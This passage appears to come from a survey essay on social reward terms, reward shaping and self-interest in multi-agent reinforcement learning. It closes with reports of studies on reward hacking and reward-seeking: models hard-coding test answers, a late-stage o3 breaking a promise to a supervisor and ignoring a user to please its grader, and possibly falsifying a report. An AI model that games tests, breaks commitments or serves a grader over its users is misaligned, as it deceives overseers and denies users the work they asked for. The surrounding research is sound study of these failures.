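The two descriptions are easier to tell apart when the game changes. Suppose the designer alters the Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by only 0.5. For a learner that weights both payoffs equally, cooperating now lowers the training reward by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it keeps training, it should learn to defect.

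If G′ is a fixed table with payoffs of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the own-reward learner in G′ keeps cooperating because its payoffs haven't changed. If the designer recalculates G′ from the new payoffs, the learner also switches to defecting. But to recalculate G′, the designer has to give the partner's new payoffs equal weight, which is the prosocial rule.

The same thing happens if a scripted program that receives no rewards replaces the partner. Cooperating no longer adds to the partner's reward, so a prosocial learner that continues training learns to defect. An own-reward learner in the fixed G′ still does best by cooperating.

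The relabelling argument therefore works for one game at a time. A social term is a rule that applies to many games, and predicting what a learner will do in the next game requires knowing that rule. This holds only while learning continues, because after training neither agent receives any more reward, and two networks with the same weights respond the same way to any partner.

### Changing the units

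Suppose one fishing boat starts to report its catch in units of 100 kilograms instead of tons. Its rewards are now ten times as large, although it catches the same fish. If its learner trains only on its own reward, each policy's return is also ten times as large, so the same policies are still optimal. The larger numbers may affect how fast it learns.

Rescaling one player's payoffs can reverse the best choice for a learner that combines or compares rewards. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 3, a first player that weights its own reward by 0.9 and its partner's by 0.1 defects, because cooperating subtracts 0.9 from its weighted total and adds only 0.3. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, cooperating adds 3 instead, so the first player cooperates. A second player that weights both rewards equally switches from cooperating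 to defecting, because cooperating still adds 1.5 to its total but now subtracts 5 instead of 0.5.

Inequity aversion has a similar problem. Two cooperators who used to get 3 each now appear to get 3 and 30, so the first player incurs a penalty for being 27 behind. Demir and colleagues avoid this by comparing how well each agent does within its own range of outcomes.

The target-angle version of social value orientation depends on the units of reward, even when everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same factor. McKee and colleagues note that this rescaling leaves the observed angle unchanged. The penalty therefore stays the same size as the rewards grow. With a target of 45° and a weight of 2, cooperating with a cooperator was better than defecting by 0.57. If all payoffs are ten times as large, it is worse by 8.43.

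| Learner | Everyone's rewards × 10 | One agent's rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Same best policies | Same best policies |
| Weighted sum | Same best policies | Best policies can change |
| Inequity aversion | Same best policies | Best policies can change |
| Target angle | Best policies can change | Best policies can change |

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studied schemes in which agents reward each other for cooperating, and found that the units of reward matter in experiments too. Suppose a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. An incentive of 1.5 is enough to outweigh that gain. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the gain becomes 10 and the same incentive is far too small.

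In one experiment, the rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma grew steadily during training. Two existing schemes that had sustained cooperation with constant rewards did worse as the rewards grew. In DRIVE, the method introduced alongside this experiment, agents exchange the differences between their rewards, which grow along with the rewards. When one player defects against a cooperator, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so in this game the defector would get 0 and the cooperator 4. DRIVE maintained cooperation throughout. But both agents' rewards grew at the same rate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two agents use different units.

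A prosocial reward therefore requires the designer to choose an exchange rate between the agents' rewards, which isn't needed when each agent trains on its own reward. This exchange rate is still implicit in the payoffs of G′.

### Shaping that leaves the best policies alone

Researchers often call adding social terms "reward shaping". The best-known theory of shaping concerns extra rewards that help an agent learn without changing which policies are best, but most social terms can change which policies are best.

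The theory responds to a common failure. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen gives a simple version in which every move has a reward of −1 and moves towards the goal add a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal.

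Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, where γ is 1, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Moving forward adds a bonus of 3 and moving back subtracts it, so going back and forth gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

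The method works because the extra rewards cancel out over time. Suppose two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9. The potential is 10 after a round of mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise, including at the start. If both agents cooperate in the first round, each earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each further round of cooperation adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and if cooperation never ends, these deductions add up to −9 after discounting. If cooperation breaks down in the second round instead, each agent loses 10, which is 9 after discounting. Either way, the total is zero. In general, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, whatever the agent does.

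Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as one without it that starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. A potential thus works like an initial guess about which states are good.

### Shaping with several agents

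With several agents, a potential-based extra reward still shifts all of an agent's returns by the same amount for any fixed behaviour by the others. The agent's best replies don't change, so neither do the Nash equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved this result. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

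A potential can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this by running each experiment 100 times in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a risky state. In the risky state, the two agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't.

| Extra reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Agents reached the reward of 10 in 72% of cases |
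| Potential that favours matching | Agents reached the reward of 10 in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Agents settled on the safe reward of 9 |
| Bonuses without a potential | Agents settled on mismatching |

In the third case, the agents had a misleading guide but still reached an equilibrium of the original game. In the last case, they received bonuses of 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for mismatching. Mismatching then earned 30 (10 + 30 − 10) and matching only 20 (10 + 10), so the bonuses created a new equilibrium.

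### Why most social terms are not shaping in this sense

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, potential-based shaping can't produce cooperation. It adds the same reward whatever the players do, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Weighting both players' rewards equally makes cooperation the best choice, so the term that adds the other player's reward can't come from a potential. Most prosocial designs aim to change the equilibria in this way.

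A social term without a potential doesn't always change a learner's best policies, though. A learner that gives its partner's reward a weight of 0.1 still does best to defect in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. But without a potential, there is no guarantee that the best policies will stay the same in every game.

Inequity aversion seems to do some of both. Its early penalties help agents learn, which is the usual purpose of shaping, but they also change which actions are best in Dictate apples, which potential-based shaping could not do. The looser use of "shaping" is also common outside this field. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on extra rewards that don't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

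*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) is a rare example of social shaping in the strict sense. Its agents played the repeated game, where cooperation can already be an equilibrium, so a potential function could steer them towards it. They led adaptive opponents to cooperate stably and learned the best reply to opponents with a fixed strategy. Devlin and Kudenko class the extra reward as potential-based. An agent trained with it has the same best policies as one trained only on its own reward in the same game, even though the designers added the extra reward to encourage cooperation.

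## Does pursuing one's own goals make an agent self-interested?

The relabelling argument resembles an older one about people. According to psychological egoism, everyone ultimately acts only for their own benefit, however generous they seem. Critics reply that a person's own goals can be about somebody else. Economists and biologists later drew similar distinctions, which help show how far the term "self-interested" applies to a learning program.

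### Whose desire it is and what it is for

The usual argument for psychological egoism is that people who act voluntarily act on their own desires, and that acting on one's own desire means seeking one's own satisfaction. By this reasoning, everyone seeks only their own satisfaction, and a nurse who works unpaid through an epidemic is as selfish as a thief.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered arguments of this kind in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He agreed that every desire a person acts on is that person's own, but argued that desires can be for things other than one's own happiness. Hunger is a desire for food, and revenge is a desire for another person's suffering. Butler used "self-love" only for the separate desire for one's own overall happiness. For example, someone who ruins himself to get revenge acts on his own desire but against his own interest.

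Joel Feinberg's 1958 essay *Psychological Egoism* retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was arguing that selfishness motivates all good deeds when he stopped his coach to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion asked where the selfishness was, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind if he had left them. Feinberg argues that leaving them would have troubled Lincoln only if he already cared about the pigs. He also points out that nobody can desire only the satisfaction of their desires, because there has to be some other desire to satisfy.

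An egoist can still say that Lincoln saved the pigs as a means of ending his own distress. This is a claim about what people ultimately want, and evidence can count against it. In experiments that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson had participants watch someone who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. A participant who wanted only to stop feeling distressed should have left when leaving was easy, but even then, those who felt strong empathy mostly offered to take the shocks themselves.

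Butler, Feinberg, and the economists and philosophers discussed below wrote about people, so applying their distinctions to learning programs is an inference that none of them makes. If a learner is rewarded only when other agents eat apples, that reward is still its own, in roughly the way a person's desire is their own. Calling the learner "selfish" for maximizing that reward repeats the step Butler rejected, which was to infer that a desire is self-interested because it is one's own.

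### A theory that fits every choice

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that people act only out of self-interest. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that Edgeworth didn't think this was true of most people, and asks why economists kept building on the principle. One reason he gives is that economists can define a person's interests so that every choice the person makes serves those interests.

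In revealed preference theory, if someone chooses x when y is available, the economist says that the person has "revealed" a preference for x, and assigns x a higher number, called utility, than y. Suppose Ann keeps a gift of £10 and Ben gives half of his away. The economist assigns the higher number to keeping the money for Ann and to sharing it for Ben, so both have maximized their utility. If Ann had shared and Ben had kept everything, the theory would have fitted just as well. It therefore can't predict who will share, and we can't tell whether Ben is selfish from the fact that he maximized his utility.

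The theory does rule out inconsistency, such as choosing x over y one day and y over x the next. Sen accepts that economists can derive real results about demand from this requirement. But the theory is hard to test, because people like variety and their tastes change. He expected a poll of economists to find some who thought it unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet refuted, and some who thought it plainly false. Whether or not it can be tested, an altruist can meet the consistency requirement as easily as an egoist.

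Even choices that seem inconsistent can have a good explanation. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, describes another of Sen's examples, in which someone takes a mango from a basket when there are two mangoes but takes an apple when only one mango is left. Going by choices alone, this person prefers mangoes to apples and apples to mangoes, but they leave the last mango because taking it looks greedy.

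Some of the learners behaved similarly. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher target angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. Their choices would look inconsistent to someone who recorded only whether they took a nearby apple. As in the previous case, explaining the choices requires a fact that such a record leaves out, here that a bare patch doesn't regrow.

### Selfish by effect

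Biologists also define selfishness without mentioning motives, but they don't count all behaviour as selfish. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins called a behaviour altruistic if it raises another creature's chances of survival while lowering the actor's own, and selfish if it does the opposite. He said he wasn't discussing the psychology of motives.

The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-Juggling* (1979) that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied that she had ignored his definition of "selfish". He was right, but Midgley had reason to worry about how he used the word. In *The Selfish Gene*, he urges readers to teach generosity "because we are born selfish", a claim about human character that doesn't follow from a definition about survival. He later asked readers to delete that sentence.

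Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's *Unto Others* (1998) distinguishes evolutionary altruism, which lowers the actor's fitness and raises the fitness of others, from psychological altruism, which is a desire for another's good for its own sake. A bee that dies defending its hive can be an evolutionary altruist without having any desires about other bees. A mother who feeds her child out of love is a psychological altruist, even if feeding the child also increases the number of her descendants.

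Sober and Wilson thought that experiments such as Batson's had not refuted every version of egoism, so they offered an evolutionary argument. A parent who seeks only pleasure will help a child only if the child's need distresses the parent. A parent who also wants the child to do well has a second reason to help, so natural selection should favour parents with both motives. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a direct concern for the child could evolve about as easily as distress at the child's need.

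A learner can also be altruistic in its effects when its reward has no term for others. The naive learner that faced Lee and colleagues' discovered rule trained only on its own reward. It earned less than it would have from mutual defection, while its partner, at the reported rates of cooperation, earned about 4.4 a round instead of 1. If we replace chances of survival with payoffs, the naive learner is an altruist by Dawkins's definition.

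### Two boys and two apples

Sen's own distinction between sympathy and commitment concerns motives. If knowing that others are being tortured makes someone feel sick, that is sympathy, because concern for others affects the person's own welfare. If the knowledge doesn't make them feel worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than some available alternative.

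He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got.

Sen argues that the first boy would have lost nothing if his hypothetical choice had been based on sympathy, because he would have wanted his friend to enjoy the large apple, and his friend is now eating it. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment.

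The example is less clear than it looks. The first boy ends up with the small apple no matter who chooses, so his anger seems to be about his friend's manners. In a chapter on norms and commitment, Peacock discusses the economist Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that the story shows commitment, and describes the first boy as following a norm.

Suppose the learners described earlier face the same choice, with the large apple worth 3 and the small one worth 1. A learner that gives its partner's reward a weight above 1/2 takes the small apple. An inequity-averse learner gets 3 − 2β for taking the large apple and 1 − 2α for taking the small one. It takes the large one if β is below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, and α is at least 0.

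If the partner chooses first and takes the large apple, the learner with the high weight gets the same training reward as if it had chosen the small apple itself, so, like the sympathetic boy, it loses nothing. For the reward to reflect a grievance like the first boy's, it would have to depend on who made the choice as well as on who got which apple. Mehta and Shah's guilt penalty does depend on who made the choice, though it applies to the learner's own choices rather than its partner's.

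### Is an inequity penalty a kind of sympathy?

Sen regards behaviour that comes from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because sympathetic people feel pleasure at others' pleasure and pain at others' pain. Helping others can therefore also increase their own utility.

Butler's reply seems to apply here too, since nobody could take pleasure in another person's good fortune without caring about it in some way. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, interprets Sen by distinguishing contemplative sympathy, which is only a feeling, such as gladness that a friend has recovered, from active sympathy, which leads a person to help. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy if it makes both people better off and the helper acts only because they expect to feel better. Such a person is egoistic because their own welfare is the final goal, even if they don't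 try to maximize it.

The penalty for being ahead in a learner's reward resembles contemplative sympathy. In the earlier example, three players had 10, 6 and 2, and the middle one had α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the poorest player gains 1 point, the middle player's utility rises by 0.125, even if the middle player did nothing to cause the gain. The penalty for being behind resembles the negative form of sympathy, which Sen notes would be better called "antipathy". If the richest player gains 1 point, the middle player's utility falls by 0.25.

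The resemblance to Sen's sympathy is weaker for agents that only estimate each other's rewards. Peacock argues that sympathy in Sen's sense requires knowledge. If someone feels happier because they wrongly believe that a friend is happy, their welfare depends on that belief rather than on the friend's welfare. Similarly, when a benevolent agent misjudges what its partner gains, its reward term depends on its own estimate rather than on the partner's actual gain.

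Active sympathy is harder to find in a learner because it requires a motive. A designer can at least check whether the helpful behaviour depends on the penalty. In Dictate apples, agents penalized for being ahead gave their apples away. If the designer removed the penalty and kept training them, the agents should learn to stop giving apples away.

### Three meanings of self-interest

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen divided the economists' assumption of self-interest into three. Cudd explains them as follows:

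- **Self-centred welfare:** a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption.
- **Self-welfare goal:** a person's only goal is to maximize their own welfare.
- **Self-goal choice:** a person always chooses what best achieves their own goals, whatever others' goals may be.

A person can meet some of these conditions and not others:

| Person | Self-centred welfare | Self-welfare goal | Self-goal choice |
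|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about their own consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helps others in order to relieve their own distress at others' suffering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works for a cause that costs them money and gives them no pleasure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps a rule even when breaking it would serve their own goals better | Either | Either | No |

If we treat a learner's training reward as its goal, an own-reward learner satisfies self-goal choice by construction. So do an inequity-averse learner and a fully altruistic one, because the algorithm treats their training rewards in the same way. Self-goal choice therefore doesn't distinguish "selfish" learners from prosocial ones.

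The other two conditions might separate them, but both refer to a person's welfare. If an agent's training reward counted as its welfare, an own-reward learner would meet both. A learner with a weighted sum would fail the first and meet the second, much like the person in the table who helps to relieve their own distress. But nothing in the formula shows that a higher training reward is good for the agent. (Whether artificial agents have any welfare is a separate question.)

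The split also shows that a social dilemma can arise without selfishness. Suppose two unpaid trustees each manage money for a different charity, and their choices give the charities the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each trustee pursues only the good of their own charity, both defect, and each charity gets £1,000 instead of the £3,000 it would get if both cooperated. Neither trustee gains any money personally. The dilemma arises because they have different goals and each pursues only their own.

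### Trustees and tentmakers

The economist Philip Wicksteed made a similar point in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), observing that trustees often drive harder bargains for the people they represent than they would for themselves. He also gave the example of the apostle Paul, who worked as a tentmaker. Paul was hardly an egoist, but he need not have been thinking about his customers' good while he made tents.

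Wicksteed concluded that people in an economic relation are not necessarily egoists. He distinguished economic relations by the fact that neither party acts for the sake of the other, which he called "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". A trader can care about family, church and country, as long as concern for the other party doesn't influence the deal. Cudd uses the word more broadly, for the assumption that people take no interest in others' interests.

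In Wicksteed's sense, non-tuism describes how someone treats a particular partner. Gao and Ventresca's agents earn extra reward when their neighbours in a network collect apples, so by analogy they are non-tuist towards agents outside their neighbourhood but not towards their neighbours. An own-reward learner is non-tuist towards everyone in the game. "Non-tuist" may be the most accurate of the economists' terms for such a learner, because it describes what the training reward leaves out without implying anything about what is good for the learner.

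Modern economists often separate utility from self-interest too, by using "utility" for any consistent ranking of outcomes. A trustee's utility can then rise with a charity's income. But economists tend to slip back into the older meaning, which ties utility to self-interest. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the content of self-interest, but objects that they still treat rationality as only the pursuit of self-interest.

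### Can anyone choose against their own goals?

Sen first used "commitment" to mean that people can choose against their own welfare. By 1985 he was making the stronger claim that they can choose on the basis of something other than their own goals. In his example from *The Idea of Justice* (2009), a passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sunshine when a neighbour asks to have the blind down to see a computer game better. The passenger thinks the game is silly and has no wish to promote it, but lowers the blind anyway. According to Sen, the passenger is letting the neighbour pursue a goal without adopting it.

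The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person can't act without pursuing a goal of their own. He accepts that commitments can modify a person's goals, but finds the idea that they could displace those goals unintelligible. On the usual account, to act is to pursue some goal in the light of one's beliefs. A passenger who lowers the blind on purpose has therefore acquired a goal, even if it is only to oblige a neighbour for an hour. In *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), Pettit suggests that Sen counts only lasting goals that fit together in a system. Commitment in Sen's sense would then mean forming a new goal, perhaps for one occasion, that puts another person's good first.

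Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, also rejects Sen's claim, but for a different reason. He wants economists to use "preference" only for a person's ranking of the options after taking everything into account, including commitments (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). The passenger likes sunshine but, on balance, prefers to lower the blind, so ordinary choice theory can describe the decision.

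Both objections seem strong against the idea that people act on no goal of their own. But neither implies egoism, because Pettit and Hausman allow a person's goals or preferences to be about someone else. They disagree with Sen about whether people's choices always follow their own goals, not about whether those goals are always self-interested.

Hans Bernhard Schmid sides with Sen. As Peter and Schmid put it, he thinks acting on a goal other than one's own makes good sense when the goal is collective. Two people carrying a piano upstairs have a goal that "we" get it there, which may not be the same as two separate goals. It isn't clear that teams of learners with a common reward have a collective goal like this, because each algorithm receives its own copy of the reward and can train without representing a "we".

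Cudd states the difficulty as a dilemma. Acting on a commitment that comes from outside the agent doesn't express the agent's own agency, but a commitment that comes from inside is one of the agent's goals after all. Her solution is to widen the idea of agency to include "tacit commitments", norms that people have absorbed and follow without thinking. Someone who cooks the food of their homeland out of habit may be following such a norm without aiming at anything.

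Some trained agents behave in a similar way. An agent that learned not to strip a patch because others fined it for doing so would keep sparing the patch after training, when fines no longer affect its policy. But Cudd's account requires an agent to respond to norms, and the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it is doing that or just repeating an action that training reinforced.

### Could a reward term represent commitment?

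Some learners act against their own interests, at least as measured by their rewards, but this isn't enough for commitment. Sen excludes acts that harm the person acting only because that person failed to foresee the consequences. By the same reasoning, the agents that ate red mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms weren't acting from commitment, because they had failed to discover that green ones gave more reward.

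Sen also gives a broader definition of commitment that includes people who do their duty when it benefits them, as long as they would also have done it in some case where it didn't. This test fails for an agent that has finished training. Suppose the designer removes the penalty from an agent trained on Dictate apples. The network keeps giving its apples away because changes in reward no longer alter its policy. It would pass Sen's test, but so would any program with a fixed response. Peacock avoids this problem by defining commitment through the reason for a choice. A committed choice may raise or lower the person's welfare, as long as their reason for making it doesn't depend on whether they gain or lose.

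A designer could try to represent a commitment to cooperate by penalizing the learner each time it defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting always gains a player 1, so any penalty above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. For Pettit or Hausman, this might be a fair model of how commitment affects behavior, because a commitment changes a person's goals or ranking much as the penalty changes the training reward. It can't represent commitment in Sen's stronger sense, because the penalty becomes part of the total that the algorithm maximizes, and the learner cooperates because that now gives the higher total. The same would be true of any other term added to the reward.

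A fine also reduces the reward for defecting by a set amount, so the learner will defect if the payoffs grow large enough. This doesn't distinguish it from people, who also break promises when enough is at stake. The designer could instead remove the option to defect, so that the learner cooperates however large the payoffs are. These two designs match the two sides of Cudd's dilemma, with the ban imposed on the learner from outside and the fine made part of its goal. Yet an observer might be unable to tell them apart, because a fine of 100 should lead to the same behaviour as a ban when no payoff is above 4.

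Sen's more elaborate model, as Cudd describes it, is a meta-ranking, in which people rank the different preferences they might have or act as if they had. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma could decide to act as if they were in an assurance game, where each most wants to cooperate if the other will. If both do so and trust each other, they each get 3 instead of 1, which is better by their original preferences.

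Reinforcement learning has something like a meta-ranking, but the learner doesn't do the ranking. Singh and colleagues compared reward functions by the fitness they produced, and Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to make the comparison. A learner trained on the payoffs of an assurance game also has no original preferences to set aside, because the extrinsic reward of the Prisoner's Dilemma plays no part in its training.

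The policy-update method of Mohamed and colleagues, which takes account of other agents' gains without adding them to the reward, may come closest to what Sen describes. If we treat the reward function as the agent's goal, the agent learns to depart from that goal in ways that benefit others. Pettit could reply that the agent's real goal is whatever the updates favour. On Peacock's account, neither description would give the agent's reason for cooperating, and the update formula doesn't give one either.

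## Does training on a reward give an agent a motive or an interest of its own?

An update formula describes how training changes a policy, but not whether the trained policy aims at reward or whether reward is good for the agent. A person can want something without benefiting from it, as when a smoker wants a cigarette, or benefit from something without wanting it, as when a baby gets a vaccine. Two of Sen's three conditions for self-interest refer to a person's own welfare, so a learner can meet them only if things can be good or bad for it.

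### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward will probably not be the main goal of an agent trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. When reward makes an action more likely, it does so by strengthening whatever calculations in the network led to that action.

Suppose a Cleanup agent sees a patch of green, turns towards it and eats an apple. The training update strengthens the connections that led from the green patch to the turn. If nothing in the network represented the reward, the update had no reward-related calculation to strengthen. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has overtones of pleasure, with "cognition-updater".

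Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later learns what the button does and could press it itself. But training has strengthened the calculations that lead it to put trash away, and it has never acted for the sake of the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to start. A robot that cared about clearing trash would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

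Turner argues that training a policy to earn a lot of reward need not make it aim at reward, because training equally favours aiming at anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal square, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but most animals have no concept of descendants and so cannot aim at leaving them.

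*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows part of this in a very small policy stored as a table. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave some actions an extra trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait, its frequency could not change.

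They predicted these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose half of an agent's routes to an apple cross a red square, and 80% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If each route became more or less common in proportion to its success, the share of routes that cross red would rise from 50% to 67%, even though only apples earn reward.

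Tendencies an agent picks up incidentally in training can dominate its behavior when the environment changes. One well-known agent learned to run to the right through a video-game level, though its designers meant it to collect a coin. Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) studied this kind of failure across more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as one cause.

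### Agents that plan or remember

Turner later added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent has no explicit model of how its actions change the world. Some other agents use predicted reward to choose actions. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, simulates possible continuations and favours moves that it predicts will lead to a win. If someone changed its program to count losses as wins, its search would favour losing moves once its simulated games reached an end. A deep Q-network is somewhere in between. It chooses actions by their estimated return, but the estimates come from past training and stay the same if the reward changes after training ends.

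Critics also point out that policy-gradient training can produce a network that responds to reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. A network without memory that trained when the left lever gave the reward will keep choosing left after the rewards swap. A network that receives its past rewards as input and has trained on many games with such swaps can change levers after a few unrewarded pulls, without further training.

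This limits Turner's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the second network has a motive to get reward. A one-line program that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after several failures would behave in much the same way without representing reward as a goal.

Another reply relies on convergence theorems, which prove that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that these proofs require the agent to try every action, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. This answer is weaker for the games in this field, because a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma can easily try both actions many times, and a Cleanup agent can fall into the river of waste repeatedly without harm. But even where a theorem applies, it guarantees only which actions the agent takes, not what the network represents.

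Turner notes that reward shaping is another reason not to treat every reward as a statement of what is worth having, because a shaping bonus is there only to help the agent learn.

### Does cheating show that a model wants reward?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes get reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a function may instead write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some readers took it as proof that Turner was wrong.

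Turner has since replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, the model satisfies the literal wording of the task in an unintended way, as with the test cases. In reward optimization, it seeks the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Most known cases are specification gaming. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or may be seeking reward as a means to something else.

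The distinction is fair, but it makes the original claim harder to test because both kinds of agent will often behave the same way. Turner has also given up one of the earlier arguments. A robot that starts with random weights has no concept of reward, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and about AI systems that seek it. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the model's existing reasoning about reward. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

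### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to such a motive in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output during training) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

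The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If the two copies then write code in different styles, each matching what its documents said the grader preferred, the model is more sensitive to the grader than to users.

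Describing only one party's preference didn't work. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, so it adopted the style. Describing two parties with opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

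They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover every combination of two parties (from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law), one of three features of coding style, and a direction of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew over the reinforcement learning run. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, their choices changed comparatively little.

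In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
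|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 when measured in log-odds, which the researchers prefer because percentages near 0 or 100 can distort the comparison. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader. For one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

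This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes about its grader. The late version of o3 usually gave up the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty, which comes close to Turner's choice of reward over the completed task. In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, a user asked for an odd number. The model saw a note that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it deliberately ignored the user.

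The effect grew clearly in only two of the four main coding evaluations, and results in the other two were mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, though it doesn't refute the result for o3, a different model with different training.

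The definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as keeping its goals from being changed. A model could seek approval as an end without being selfish in the ordinary sense, because it need not gain anything from pleasing the grader.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It splits the change in how often a trait appears into separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure each one. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

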